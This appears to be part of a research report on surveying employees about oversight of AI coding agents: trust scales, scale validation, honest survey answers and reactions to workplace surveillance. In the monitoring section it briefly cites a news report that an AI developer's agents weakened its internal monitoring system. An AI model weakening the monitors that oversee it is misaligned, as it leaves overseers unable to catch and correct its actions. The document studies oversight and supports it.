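All these items refer to "the system" or "the AI assistant". Some other scales have separate items for different targets. HRI Scale Database's *Trust in Automation (TiA)* (2025) lists the 19 items of a scale by the psychologist Moritz Körber, including both "The system works reliably" and "The developers are trustworthy". Oversight involves at least four targets, and an employee depends on each for something different.

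Suppose the developer and a colleague rate their trust in each target from 1 to 7. The numbers are invented.

| Target | What the employee depends on it to do | Developer | Colleague |
|---|---|---|---|
| The coding agent | Do the work without causing damage | 6 | 3 |
| The monitor | Flag dangerous commands and few harmless ones | 2 | 5 |
| The analysts who read the log | Act on alerts and use the log only to check the agent | 5 | 2 |
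| The employer | Support people who stop the agent in good faith | 3 | 6 |
| Average | | 4 | 4 |

Both people average 4, but their attitudes are very different. The developer trusts the agent and thinks the monitor is useless, so she will probably find its prompts disruptive and may switch them to automatic approval. Even if she notices something wrong, she may hesitate to stop the agent because she doubts that the company would support her after a false alarm. The security team could show her what the monitor has caught, or repair it if it has caught nothing. Management could promise in writing not to penalise false alarms.

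Her colleague is wary of the agent but trusts the monitor and the company. However, he suspects that the analysts pass the log to managers. He might move some of his work to a private laptop to avoid the log, while still sincerely supporting the monitoring of AI. Limiting access to the log might address his concern, which better prompts would not.

These readings are plausible but untested, because the searches described earlier found no validated set of questions for all four targets. Some scores would also need splitting, because the analysts could be excellent at acting on alerts but careless with personal information. Many employees have no basis for judging a monitor because they never see what it misses, so the questionnaire should let them answer "don't know".

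A high score for the monitor is ambiguous too. The colleague's 5 may mean that he takes its warnings seriously, or that he has stopped reading commands because he assumes the monitor will catch anything bad.

### Trust and the felt need to check

High trust in an AI system can make oversight seem unnecessary. In *Following Delegation Traces to Study Human Oversight in Interaction with Multimodal AI* (Chiatti, Matteucci and Schiaffonati, 2026), 56 participants, mostly computer science and engineering students, inspected answers to seven questions about videos. After each one, they rated their trust from 0 to 4 and chose what they would do with a similar task in future: reject the AI's help, use it and check the output independently, or delegate the task fully.

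Participants chose full delegation in only 3 of 175 cases when they rated their trust at 0 to 2, in 18 of 153 at 3, and in 27 of 64 at 4. The same person was also more willing to delegate after an answer they trusted more than usual. But most people can usually trust an AI system and still want to check it. Even at ratings of 3 and 4 combined, participants kept some control in 79% of cases, usually by choosing to check.

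Participants also became more willing to delegate over the seven tasks, even at the same level of trust. The odds of choosing a stronger form of delegation rose by about 22% per task. Chiatti and colleagues treat this as exploratory because they can't tell whether learning, fatigue or habit caused it. If the pattern holds for coding agents, a developer could check an agent's work less and less while her trust score stays the same. However, the choices were hypothetical, and answering seven video questions is very different from working with one agent for months.

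Time pressure is another reason to skip checks. In *Usable Is Not Enough* (2026), 22 of 63 people who had briefly tried an AI tool for literature reviews said they would accept its summaries and reports without further checking. Those who expected the tool to save more time were more willing to do so (a correlation of .30). People interviewed for *Looks Fine to Me* adjusted their checking to their confidence in the AI, but also to the stakes, the time available and their interest in the task, none of which a trust scale covers.

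### The complacency scale

In research on automation, complacency means watching an automated system less closely than one should, typically because other tasks demand attention. Complacency *potential* is a person's general tendency to do this. A scale from the early 1990s measured it with questions about particular technologies, some of which are now obsolete, such as video recorders. A revised version from 2019 has ten items about automation in general. Several mention being busy, because the scale's developers reasoned that nearly everyone would claim to watch carefully if they had no competing task.

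The developers tested the items on 475 online respondents and found two factors of five items each. *Alleviating Workload* covers handing work over to automation (for example, "Automation should be used to ease people's workload"). *Monitoring* covers watching the automation afterwards (for example, "Constantly monitoring an automated system's performance is a waste of time"). Despite its name, a high Monitoring score means that a person sees little need to monitor. The two scores correlated only .14, and the developers recommend treating them as separate scales.

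To test whether the scores had predictive value, the developers asked respondents to imagine being very busy and say how often they would watch an automated system in five risky situations, such as riding in a self-driving car. Respondents with higher Monitoring scores said they would watch less often (correlation −.38). The correlation was −.07 for Alleviating Workload, too small to distinguish from zero, and −.15 for a general tendency to trust machines.

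This is probably the most useful result for oversight in the trust and complacency literature, because it separates enthusiasm for AI from willingness to check its work, which employers may easily confuse. A developer who hands as much work as possible to the agent may still read every deletion command carefully, while another who rarely uses the agent may consider reading its commands a waste of time. A survey about enthusiasm for AI would identify the first developer as the risk, although the second is more likely to miss a problem.

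The evidence is still thin. The situations were imaginary, and saying that monitoring is a waste of time is close to saying that one would seldom monitor. Most respondents knew automation from everyday products like car navigation and had never supervised an AI agent. Any questionnaire about complacency is also limited because people may not notice their own. One person interviewed for *Looks Fine to Me* said that when really busy, they might not even realise they were working mindlessly.

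Self-reports about checking can predict behaviour, though. In *Beyond AI Literacy*, a review of 24 studies, Verí (2026) describes a 13-item scale of critical thinking in AI use, tested on 1,341 people in six studies. People with higher scores checked AI output more often and in more varied ways, and they judged the truth of claims more accurately in a fact-checking task with a GPT-based tool. Checking facts differs from approving an agent's commands, but the complacency scale, which lacks such evidence, could be tested in a similar way against logged approvals and interruptions.

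### Trust that follows performance

A safety team should not simply try to raise or lower trust in an AI system. *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) describes the pilots of an Airbus A320 who trusted the autopilot and failed to take over as it flew the aircraft into a crash. It also describes the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, who did not intervene when an automated navigation system malfunctioned. The ship drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground. Both crews might have looked like satisfied users on a trust questionnaire shortly before these accidents.

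Lee and See call the missing element calibration, the match between a person's trust and the system's trustworthiness. People rely on a system too much when they trust it more than its performance warrants, and too little when they trust it less. The developer's rating of 6 for the agent therefore can't be judged good or bad until someone has measured how often the agent goes wrong.

Trust ratings are hard to compare with an agent's actual error rate, because no error rate corresponds to a 6 on a seven-point scale. The survey could instead ask developers to estimate how many of 1,000 deletion commands from the agent would be mistaken. If a developer answers 1 and an audit finds 20, she trusts the agent too much, at least for deletions. Because trust can vary from task to task, the team should ask about each kind of command separately. Surveying people again after an update would show whether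 their estimates change with the agent's performance.

Well-calibrated trust does not by itself determine how much to check. Suppose that 1 in 1,000 deletion commands is mistaken and that a mistaken deletion costs the insurer $50,000. If reading a command always reveals the mistake, it saves $50 on average:

1/1,000 × $50,000 = $50

That is worth a minute of the developer's time, even though she would be right to expect almost every deletion to be fine. If she were reading formatting changes that cost $10 to undo, reading would be worth only one cent at the same error rate.

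People may also fail to notice when a system becomes less dependable. In *Perceived System Predictability*, Schuff, Adel and Vu (2026) developed six items about how predictable a system feels, such as "I can tell which responses the system will likely give". In one of their experiments, 200 people saw 20 decisions by a simple program that labelled restaurant reviews positive or negative, and then predicted its decisions on new reviews. Adding random noise to the program's calculations for some participants made their predictions clearly less accurate, but had no detectable effect on how predictable the program felt to them or how much they trusted it.

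Only 25 people saw each of the two noisy versions, so the experiment could have missed a small drop in trust. Schuff and colleagues suggest that participants relied on their own reading of the reviews and mistook this for an understanding of the program. Something similar could happen to a developer who knows what a sensible command looks like and assumes that the agent will produce one. If so, a company could not rely on falling trust scores to detect that an agent had become erratic.

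In the same experiment, after controlling for the other ratings, participants who trusted the program more predicted its behaviour less accurately, while those who found it more predictable did somewhat better. On its own, perceived predictability was almost unrelated to accuracy (a correlation of .05), and it correlated .56 with trust, which makes their separate effects hard to estimate. The results suggest that neither rating can replace a test in which employees predict what the agent will do, though they do not show that trusting people generally understand AI less.

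Verí argues for distinguishing trust and reliance from each other and from dependency, a harmful pattern that includes preoccupation, negative consequences and withdrawal. Dependency could keep a developer from stopping an agent that she no longer trusts. Verí also argues that a trust score, whether high or low, can't establish good judgement, which depends on whether trust changes with the evidence and whether actions match the risk. One scale in the review distinguishes reflective, cautious, thoughtless and collaborative reliance, but people fill it in after a task, so it records what they say they did. Verí found no validated test of the full set of skills needed to control an agent, from limiting its permissions to restoring a known good state.

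### Oversight as reassurance

People may like an oversight mechanism because it makes them feel safer, whether or not it works. In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI*, an article in a psychology magazine, describes strong evidence that adding a human overseer makes people more willing to adopt AI, but only limited evidence that the overseer reduces its risks. People may assume that the overseer will catch errors, explain decisions, listen to objections or take the blame. The article warns that human oversight produces unwarranted trust when the overseer can do none of these things.

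In *Putting a human in the loop* (Sele and Chugunova, 2024), 292 participants, many of them students in Zurich, predicted how American school pupils had done in a maths test. They could take a recommendation from a statistical model or another person, knowing that the two were equally accurate on average. Participants chose the model 66% of the time when the recommendation was final. When they could adjust it, this share rose by 7 percentage points, and they were more confident in the predictions they submitted (48 out of 100, compared with 41).

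Participants' adjustments made the predictions less accurate. They were also less likely to correct recommendations with large errors than those with small ones, and when they did correct large errors, they tended to make smaller changes. The ability to override made the model more attractive but did not improve the results. Still, most participants believed that a human should almost always monitor algorithmic decisions.

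The participants were amateurs at this task and received no feedback, so trained employees who see the consequences of their decisions might do better. But a wrong recommendation can also influence the person who is supposed to correct it. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments simulating decisions about criminal defendants, in which incorrect AI support affected participants' judgements.

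Most research on reassurance concerns the public and people affected by AI decisions, and employees who do the overseeing may react differently. They could be more sceptical because they know how little time they have for each approval. They could also reassure one another. Developers might approve commands because analysts will check the log, while the analysts skim the log because a developer approved each command. Both groups would then sincerely report that they trust the company's oversight.

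High employee approval of a mechanism is poor evidence that it works. A company could learn more by running a drill in which the monitor misses harmless test commands it should flag, telling some staff about the misses, and then surveying everyone. If the informed group trusts the monitor as much as the others do, the survey is probably measuring the comfort of having a monitor, regardless of how well it works.

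## Building and validating a scale for oversight mechanisms

A safety team that wants to survey staff about oversight mechanisms currently has to write its own questions. Suppose the insurance company's team wants a scale of 12 items, four each on monitoring, override and shutdown. *Best Practices for Developing and Validating Scales* (Boateng, Neilands and colleagues, 2018) sets out the usual steps for health and social research, which also suit this scale. The steps are slow and need several hundred respondents, so teams often skip some.

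### Deciding what to measure

The team first has to define acceptance as an attitude, an intention or a behaviour. Intention is probably the most useful choice, defined as an employee's willingness to use a mechanism when the situation calls for it, even if doing so disrupts her own work. The definition should include this disruption because almost everyone would stop a dangerous agent if it didn't affect their work.

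The three parts also need boundaries. Gaube and colleagues treat deciding whether to override as part of detecting errors, so an item about judging a suspicious command could belong under either monitoring or override. The insurer could count noticing and understanding a problem as monitoring, and deciding to refuse the command as override.

A widely reported survey illustrates the damage a poor definition can do. Writer (2026), a company that sells AI agents to businesses, worked with the research firm Workplace Intelligence to survey 1,200 employees and 1,200 executives. Writer announced that 29% of the employees admitted to "sabotaging" their company's AI strategy. Its examples of sabotage were putting company information into public tools, using unapproved tools, and declining to use AI. ITPro's *How to prevent employees from sabotaging AI rollouts* adds opting out of AI training to the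 list, and Angelo (2026), in *Gen Z workers are so fearful AI will take their job*, adds tampering with performance reviews to make AI look less effective.

The sabotage measure groups very different acts, such as skipping a training session and falsifying performance data. For a safety team, a worse problem is that it combines overrides with bypasses. The previous year's report, Writer's *Generative AI adoption in the enterprise* (2025), counted refusing AI "outputs" as sabotage. Refusing an output is an override, and sometimes it is exactly what an overseer should do. Moving company data to an unapproved tool is a bypass, because the monitoring no longer covers the work. If the sabotage rate fell from one year to the next, a safety team couldn't tell whether that was good news.

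Two of the numbers are also hard to reconcile. According to Writer's *Enterprise AI adoption in 2026* (2026), 35% of employees had entered proprietary information into public AI tools, but only 29% admitted to sabotage, even though Writer lists entering such information as an example of sabotage. At least 6% of employees must therefore have done it without admitting to sabotage. The survey also included only employees who already used generative AI at work, so it left out anyone who refused AI completely.

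A separate figure for each behavior is much more useful, because a safety team could act on each one. In the 2025 report, 27% of employees had entered company information into an unapproved AI tool, 20% were using tools that their employer didn't permit, and 16% had known of an AI security leak without reporting it.

### Writing the items

Researchers can derive items from theory and earlier scales, or from interviews with the people they will survey. *Scale development*, a systematic review of published practice, found that most studies combined the two, and Boateng and colleagues also recommend doing so. Interviews at the insurer might reveal reasons that no theory covers, such as embarrassment about stopping a colleague's agent. The first draft should be at least twice as long as the final scale, so the team needs to draft at least 24 items.

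The 12 survivors might look like this. They are invented examples, and nobody has tested them.

| Monitoring | Override | Shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| I would keep the monitor running even if it slowed the agent down | I would refuse a command I didn't understand, even if this delayed my work | I would stop the agent if it damaged files, even if I lost an afternoon's work |
| I would accept a log of every command the agent runs for me | I would reverse a change that broke a company rule, even if the change worked | I would stop the agent on release day if I suspected serious damage |
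| I would read alerts about the agent on the day they arrive, even in a busy week | I would refuse a command that looked wrong, even if the agent had been right all week | I would stop a colleague's agent if it was causing damage and I couldn't reach the colleague |
| I would report a gap in the log, even if reporting it meant extra work for me | I would refuse a suspicious command, even if a colleague had approved the plan | I would stop the agent even if the problem might turn out to be a false alarm |

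Employees would rate their agreement from 1 to 7. Boateng and colleagues recommend seven points for answers that run between two opposites, such as disagreement and agreement, and five for degrees of a single quality. Most of the items mention a drawback, because an item that everyone agrees with can't distinguish between employees.

Each item also needs an answer that every respondent can truthfully choose. *Uneven Self-Reported AI Use* (2026), a study of eleven teams in a software organisation, included a question about the company's AI policy with the answer "Yes, and follows it". Employees who knew the policy but ignored it had no accurate option. A team running a survey about oversight most needs to hear from these employees.

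### Expert review and trial interviews

Experts then judge whether the items cover the definition. Boateng and colleagues describe panels of five to seven people who did not write the items. Larger panels make the ratings more robust. In *Development and Preliminary Validation of College Students’ Perceived Public Health Crisis Scale*, 14 experts rated every item for relevance and clarity on a four-point scale. The researchers calculated a content validity index, which measures the experts' agreement. It ranged from .71 to .89 for single items and was .80 for the whole scale, which the researchers considered acceptable. Boateng and colleagues prefer Cohen's kappa, which discounts agreement expected by chance.

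The insurer's panel should include survey specialists and people who have supervised AI agents, who might notice that the draft has nothing on restarting an agent after a false alarm. But high agreement among the experts shows only that they share a view of the subject. For example, a panel of security managers could unanimously approve a questionnaire that omits worker surveillance.

Experts are also poor judges of how a busy developer will read a question, so researchers run trial interviews in which people explain their thinking as they answer. They usually recommend 5 to 15 interviews over two or three rounds. *Development of a self-report measure to assess sleep satisfaction* gives typical prompts, such as asking people to rephrase a question in their own words. *Validation of the DigCompThExO questionnaire for assessing exercise therapists’ competences* used interviews to check whether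 people understood the question, could recall the relevant facts, could form a judgement and could express it using the available answers.

The insurer's items could cause problems at each of these points. A developer might take "the monitor" to mean her screen. She might have to guess how she would react to an agent damaging files because she has never seen it happen. She might want to answer "it depends on whose agent it is". Interviews are good for finding such problems but not for measuring how common they are. An employee also may not admit to an interviewer from her own company that she approves commands without reading them.

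### One reliable score and three attitudes

Once several hundred employees have answered, many teams would calculate the reliability of the 12 items, find that it is high and report an average score. The usual statistic is Cronbach's alpha. Its standardised form, for items that researchers have put on a common scale, depends on only two numbers:

alpha = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Here k is the number of items and r is their mean correlation. Suppose that items about the same kind of mechanism correlate .60 and items about different kinds correlate .15. Twelve items form 66 pairs, of which 18 are within a group and 48 are across groups:

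r = (18 × 0.60 + 48 × 0.15) / 66 = 0.27

alpha = 12 × 0.27 / (1 + 11 × 0.27) = 0.82

An alpha of .82 is above the .70 that researchers commonly accept, but the scale measures three distinct attitudes. With these correlations, an employee's total on the four monitoring items would correlate only .21 with their total on the four shutdown items, and would explain less than 5% of its variance. An average over all 12 items could therefore hide that employees are happy to read logs but would never stop an agent.

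Alpha is high here largely because there are 12 items. Cortina (1993), in *What Is Coefficient Alpha?*, calculated that 12 items in three unrelated groups can still reach an alpha of .74 if the items within each group correlate .70. He also showed that, for a single score, three items need a mean correlation of .57 to reach .80, while ten items need only .28.

Omega hierarchical suits this question better because it estimates how much of the variance in the total score comes from one general factor. In the example it is .45. Another 45% of the variance comes from the three separate attitudes, and the remaining 10% is noise. *Short Forms of Wechsler Scales Assessing the Intellectually Gifted Children* gives .50 as the minimum and .75 as a better target, so the insurer's total score would fall below the minimum. Real scales show similar gaps. *Motor action observation evaluation questionnaire*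 reports an alpha of .85 but an omega hierarchical of .548, and concludes that the questionnaire measures more than one thing.

The insurer could report three scores without losing reliability. By the same formula, each group of four items has an alpha of .86, which is higher than the alpha for all 12 items together.

The .70 rule has many critics. Taber (2016) found that science education researchers often cite alpha with no interpretation beyond mentioning an arbitrary threshold. *An Aberrant Abundance of Cronbach's Alpha Values at .70* (2025) examined three large collections of published values, including more than 89,000 from industrial and organisational psychology, the field closest to this subject. It found more values at .70 than legitimate practice could explain. Researchers may have adjusted their scales until they reached .70, or journals may have been less likely to publish scales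 that fell short.

Very high values can also be a bad sign. *Coefficient Alpha* warns that they may come from near-identical items or narrow coverage. This is a reasonable worry about the three-item trust scale by McGrath and colleagues, which has an alpha of .97. If the insurer used four versions of "I would press the stop button", alpha would be very high, but the insurer would learn very little from the answers.

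Cortina argues that the necessary reliability depends on the decision. If shutdown scores have a standard deviation of 1 point and a reliability of 0.86, the typical error in one employee's score is √(1 − 0.86), or about 0.37 points. An employee who scores 5 could therefore plausibly have a true score anywhere from about 4.3 to 5.7. That is precise enough to compare the averages of two large departments, but much too imprecise to justify letting a developer who scores 5.1 supervise an agent while barring a colleague who scores 4.8.

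### Finding and testing the factors

Researchers usually remove weak items before looking for factors. A common rule is to consider dropping any item that correlates less than .30 with the total of the other items. In the example, every item passes at .47, so this check would not reveal the three attitudes either.

The rule can also remove the wrong items, as the survey of 500 hospital patients in *Patient attitudes toward artificial intelligence in Jordanian Healthcare* illustrates. Three of its 25 items concerned who should be in charge, and the researchers had assigned them to three different subscales:

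| Item on oversight | Assigned subscale | Correlation with the rest of the subscale | Alpha with the item | Alpha without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concern that AI could override the physician's judgement | Privacy and risk | .24 | .67 | .69 |
| Preference for AI alongside the physician | Empathy and human interaction | .17 | .64 | .68 |
| Preference for joint review by AI and physician | Readiness to accept AI | .26 | .62 | .71 |

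The Jordanian researchers took the poor fit of the three oversight items as a sign that oversight may be a partly separate dimension. Applying the rule mechanically would have meant deleting all three, which would have made every subscale more reliable and raised the readiness subscale's reliability to just above .70.

This reading is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak. The researchers did not run a factor analysis, so it is unknown whether the three items belong together or just fail to fit elsewhere. The preference for AI alongside the physician also had the highest agreement in the survey, 4.47 out of 5, and correlations shrink when nearly everyone gives the same answer. That can't be the whole explanation, because the item about overriding the physician averaged only 3.75. More importantly, patients benefit from a doctor's oversight without doing it themselves, whereas the insurer's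 developer would have to do the work herself.

Researchers use exploratory factor analysis to find groups of items without specifying the groups in advance. They often plot how much variance each successive component accounts for, in units of one item's variance, and look for a sharp drop. In the 12-item example, the first three values are 4.0, 2.2 and 2.2, and the other nine are all 0.4. The drop after the third suggests three factors. Each item's loading, its correlation with its factor, would be about .77. Boateng and colleagues report .40 as the usual minimum loading for keeping an item.

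Items rarely group this neatly in real data. The four monitoring items might split into two factors, because accepting a log of one's own agent is a different burden from reading alerts in a busy week. Items may also group together because they share a phrase, such as "I would stop". The team can't tell from the statistics whether such items share an attitude or just wording, so it should vary the wording and check whether the same factors appear.

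Getting a large enough sample is a problem for a single company. One rule is to have ten respondents per item, or 240 people for a 24-item draft. Other recommendations are for 200 to 300 respondents regardless of the scale's length. Boateng and colleagues cite a grading in which 100 respondents is poor, 300 is good and 1,000 is excellent, but they conclude that no single ratio suits every scale. The insurer may not have 240 employees who supervise AI agents. If so, it would have to develop the scale with other companies.

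The next step, confirmatory factor analysis, needs a new sample because accidental patterns in one set of answers can look like factors in an exploratory analysis. Researchers specify the expected structure in advance, here three factors with four items each, and test how well it reproduces the correlations among the new respondents' answers. According to Boateng and colleagues, many scale developers stop before this step, which leaves the structure a hypothesis.

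Researchers judge the match with fit indices, usually requiring a comparative fit index (CFI) of at least .95, a root mean square error of approximation (RMSEA) of at most .06 and a standardised root mean square residual (SRMR) of at most .08. The SRMR is roughly the typical gap between the correlations in the data and those the model predicts. If the insurer's team assumed one factor and weighted all 12 items equally, the model would predict a correlation of .27 for every pair of items, but the actual correlations are .60 or .15. The SRMR would be about .18, more than twice the limit.

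Experts disagree about these cutoffs as well. Some accept an RMSEA of up to .08 as fair, and most researchers give the older chi-square test little weight because it is so sensitive to sample size. A more serious limitation is that a good fit doesn't show which explanation is correct. With three factors, a model in which the attitudes are merely correlated fits exactly as well as one in which general support for oversight causes all three. The insurer therefore couldn't use the fit indices to decide whether a campaign for oversight in general would make employees more willing to shut down an agent.

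### Retests, job roles and behaviour

Alpha is calculated from a single round of answers, so it can't show whether scores are stable over time. To test that, researchers give the same employees the scale again, perhaps two weeks later, when they have forgotten their exact answers but their attitudes have had little time to change. Researchers often look for a correlation of at least .70 between the two sets of scores. A lower correlation could mean that the items are unreliable, or that an event between the two rounds changed employees' attitudes. If an AI agent deleted a customer database during those two weeks, for example, a stable shutdown score would be more worrying than a changed one, because the scale may have missed a real change in attitudes.

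A plain correlation also misses shifts that affect everyone equally. If a series of false alarms lowered every employee's score by one point, the correlation between the two surveys would still be perfect. Some versions of the intraclass correlation, another common retest statistic, count such a shift as disagreement.

Comparing job roles requires evidence of measurement invariance, meaning that the items work the same way in each role. Researchers test first whether the items form the same factors in each group, then whether the loadings are similar, and finally whether people with the same underlying attitude give similar answers. The DigCompThExO study tested invariance for gender, but job role probably matters more for oversight.

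Reading alerts on the day they arrive is part of a security analyst's job but extra work for a developer. Analysts would therefore agree with an item about this more often, even if they were no more willing than developers to accept monitoring. Without a test of the final stage, the team might praise the analysts for a difference that comes from the question. A common rule allows the comparative fit index (CFI) to fall by no more than .01 at each stage. The test needs large groups, so if the insurer has only five engineers who maintain the monitor, interviewing them is a better use of time.

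The steps above show that people answer consistently and that their answers have a certain structure, but a scale can pass them all without predicting what employees do. Only a test of criterion validity shows whether someone with a high shutdown score would stop a faulty agent. The team could survey employees, wait some weeks and then compare their scores with logged behaviour in a drill. Each score needs its own criterion, namely whether employees read alerts, refuse bad commands or stop a faulty session.

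The correlation will look smaller than it really is, because both measurements contain error:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the score × reliability of the behaviour measure)

One drill is an unreliable measure of how a person generally behaves, since she might have been tired or in a meeting. If the drill's reliability is .40 and the shutdown score's is .86, a true correlation of .50 between them would appear as about .29. Repeating the drill would help more than adding survey questions. This kind of correlation has no accepted minimum, so the team should decide beforehand what size would be useful. It should also check whether the new scale predicts behaviour better than a four-item measure of general attitudes to AI. If the four-item measure did equally well, using it instead would save a great deal of work.

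### Candour in surveys run by an employer

Even a well-built scale fails if employees don't answer truthfully. The insurer's staff have reasons to be careful when their employer asks whether they ignore alerts. In the Writer survey, 60% of executives planned to lay off employees who couldn't or wouldn't use AI. A developer who often stops her agent might fear that admitting it would lead management to see her as one of those employees.

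Leaving out names does little to protect an employee if the questionnaire asks for team, role and years of service, because the combination may identify her. The best protection is an outside researcher who collects the answers and gives the company only averages for groups of a minimum size, such as ten people. With employees' consent, the researcher can also hold the codes that link answers to logs, since a fully anonymous survey would make it impossible to compare answers with behaviour. Employees should answer on a screen rather than to an interviewer, which Boateng and colleagues note may increase reports of sensitive behaviour. In *Uneven Self-Reported AI Use*, the interviewer was a member of staff, which may have influenced the answers.

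For the most sensitive questions, such as whether someone has ever switched off the monitor, the researcher can use randomised response. Each employee privately tosses a coin, answers "yes" if it lands heads and tells the truth if it lands tails. Nobody can infer anything certain from a single "yes", but the overall rate is still recoverable:

share answering "yes" = 0.5 + 0.5 × true share

If 60% answer "yes", the true share is about 20%. However, the method makes this estimate less precise. With 200 employees, the 95% confidence interval would run from roughly 6% to 34%, and the answers could not be used to predict what any particular person does.

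Employees may also shade their answers to look good, even when nobody can identify them. The direction of this bias is hard to predict, because employees may exaggerate how carefully they check at a company that prizes safety but hide their caution at one that prizes speed. They may also under-report their use of AI. *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025) cites evidence of this, and found that concern about one's image can deter people from using AI at work even when avoiding it hurts their performance.

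Questions about specific occasions leave less room for flattering answers. "Of the last ten commands you approved, how many did you read in full?" is harder to answer flatteringly than "Do you check commands carefully?" Offering two respectable answers also helps, such as by asking whether an employee would rather stop an agent too early and lose some work, or wait for better evidence and risk more damage. The team can compare answers with logs for a sample of commands to estimate how much people exaggerate.

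Some employees will not answer, and they may differ from those who do. Suppose the insurer invites 400 people, 100 reply and 80 of those say they would stop a faulty agent. The true share among all 400 could be anywhere from 20%, if none of the non-respondents would, to 95%, if all of them would. More replies from similarly enthusiastic employees wouldn't solve this. The team should record how many people it invited, which *Uneven Self-Reported AI Use* could not establish, and give everyone paid time to respond. It can then choose a few dozen non-respondents at random, make a serious effort to reach them and compare their answers with the earlier ones.

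The last distortion affects correlations. People who tend to agree with statements, or who are in a good mood that day, give higher ratings throughout a questionnaire. If this effect accounts for 20% of the variance in two scores, they will correlate .20 even when the attitudes behind them are unrelated. This could explain the weak link between the groups in the 12-item example. An effect that accounted for 15% of the variance in every item would produce correlations of .15 between items in different groups, without any general support for oversight.

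Reversing some items, for example "I would let the agent finish", offsets a tendency to agree, but it can make the reversed items form a separate factor only because of their wording. The distrust items in the Trust in Automation Scale may have this problem. Measuring attitudes and intentions some weeks apart removes the effect of a passing mood, but not of a lasting habit. The most effective remedy is to take one of the two measurements from another source, such as stops recorded in a drill. A habit of ticking high numbers can't explain a correlation between those stops and shutdown scores from a questionnaire.

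## Reactions to monitoring: being recorded and having to watch

When a company monitors an AI agent, the developer who instructs the agent has to accept that the log contains her instructions, and the analyst who reads the log has to do work that many people find dull. Either of them can resent their part while agreeing that somebody should check the agent.

### Two meanings of "AI monitoring"

A log that left out the developer's instructions would be of little use for checking the agent. Suppose the insurer's agent deletes a customer table. If the developer asked it to clear old test data, the agent made a serious mistake, but if she named that table, it did what she told it. The analyst can only tell which happened by reading her instructions.

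Companies already monitor AI agents that work for their own staff. OpenAI, for example, has an internal system to detect misbehaviour by its agents during coding tasks, according to *OpenAI says its AI agents weakened internal monitoring system* in The Straits Times.

Monitoring can also record people outside the company's staff. In *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026) followed eight university tutors who oversaw an AI learning assistant by reading its conversations with 159 statistics students. Half of what the tutors read was written by students. The students knew about this and could opt out, and the tutors saw no names, but some tutors shared anonymised conversations with each other through private channels. This was probably harmless, but a developer might mind if analysts shared her clumsier instructions to an AI, and in a team of five,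 colleagues could probably tell who wrote them even with her name removed.

A survey question such as "Are you comfortable with AI monitoring?" could therefore refer to the checking of the agent or to the checking of the employee. Two items separate these meanings:

- "I am comfortable with the security team reading the agent's log to check what the agent did"
- "I am comfortable with my manager reading the agent's log to judge how I work"

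A developer who supports monitoring but objects to worker surveillance might answer 6 and 2 on a seven-point scale. On a single question covering both, she might answer 4, which would look like lukewarm support for both. A colleague who answers 2 and 2 doesn't want anyone to read the log, so limiting managers' access probably wouldn't satisfy him.

The two items differ in both who reads the log and why, so the gap between the answers doesn't show which of these matters. A third item, in which the manager reads the log to check what the agent did, would help separate them. Asking employees whether they believe that nobody uses the log to judge them would also be useful.

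Nobody has tested these items, but they expose a flaw in the previous section's draft scale. Its item "I would accept a log of every command the agent runs for me" doesn't specify who would read the log or why.

### Measuring resistance to worker surveillance

Research on worker surveillance is much older than research on monitoring AI agents. Questionnaires about worker surveillance often cover intrusion, fairness and autonomy. The items below are invented examples for the insurer's log.

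| Construct | What it covers | Example item |
|---|---|---|
| Intrusion | Whether the recording reaches things that are none of the employer's business | "The log captures things about me that my employer doesn't need to know" |
| Fairness | Whether the employer records and judges people by a fair procedure | "I could challenge a wrong conclusion that someone drew from the log" |
| Autonomy | Whether people feel free to work in their own way | "I can experiment with the agent without worrying about who will see it" |

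The answers can differ, as when a developer thinks the procedure is fair but still stops experimenting because an analyst could be reading. These items cover only attitudes, so researchers ask separately about intentions to resist and about counterproductive behaviour at work.

On average, the effects of electronic surveillance are small. Siegel, König and Lazar (2022) meta-analysed 70 samples in *The impact of electronic monitoring on employees' job satisfaction, stress, performance, and counterproductive work behavior* and found that surveillance correlated −.10 with job satisfaction, .11 with stress, .09 with counterproductive behaviour and −.01 with performance. Ravid, White and colleagues (2023) used 94 samples in *A meta-analysis of the effects of electronic performance monitoring on work outcomes* and also found no evidence that surveillance improves performance. Stress was higher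 whatever form the surveillance took, and employees had more positive attitudes where employers monitored them more openly and less invasively.

A correlation of .11 accounts for about 1% of the variance in stress, so knowing that a company monitors its staff barely helps predict how stressed any one employee is. Particular systems can still provoke strong reactions that the average hides, and the finding about openness suggests that design matters. For a safety team, the .09 correlation with counterproductive behaviour may be the most relevant, because that outcome is the closest to bypassing a mechanism. The two are still only loosely related, since most of this research concerns employers who measure people's own performance.

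People seem to react worse to being monitored by an algorithm than by a person. *Algorithmic versus human surveillance leads to lower perceptions of autonomy and increased resistance* (Schlund and Zitek, 2024) reports four experiments in which participants recalled surveillance from their own lives, generated ideas under surveillance or imagined working in a call centre. Those under algorithmic surveillance felt less autonomous in three of the experiments and stated stronger intentions to resist in two. They also performed worse in both experiments where they generated ideas.

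Participants in the call-centre experiment reacted more mildly when they read that the algorithm would help them develop and not evaluate them, which is a good reason to include the purpose in a survey item. However, the insurer would be telling its developers that the log is not about them at all, which they may find harder to believe.

### A Dutch experiment on workplace safety

Nikolova (2026) tested reactions to surveillance for safety purposes in *Let Me Check on You*. In October and November 2025, 2,172 Dutch adults from a nationally representative panel read about a 40-year-old man on a factory assembly line. They rated how satisfied he was with his job and how meaningful and socially useful he found it, each from 1 to 7, and chose a fair monthly wage for him.

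The factory then introduced a new safety system to detect hazards such as faulty machines, missing protective gear and tired workers. Each participant read one of three randomly assigned descriptions, in which the system consisted of trained supervisors, AI, or both. They then rated the job again, along with the system's effectiveness and its respect for workers' privacy and dignity.

The table shows how many standard deviations the ratings for the two AI systems differed from those for human supervisors. An asterisk marks differences statistically significant at the 5% level.

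| Rating | AI only | AI and supervisors |
|---|---|---|
| Job satisfaction | −0.15* | −0.12* |
| Meaningfulness | −0.11* | −0.11* |
| Social usefulness | −0.10* | −0.10* |
| Fair wage | −0.02 | −0.04 |
| Respect for dignity | −0.39* | −0.37* |
| Respect for privacy | −0.44* | −0.43* |
| Effectiveness | −0.08 | 0.03 |

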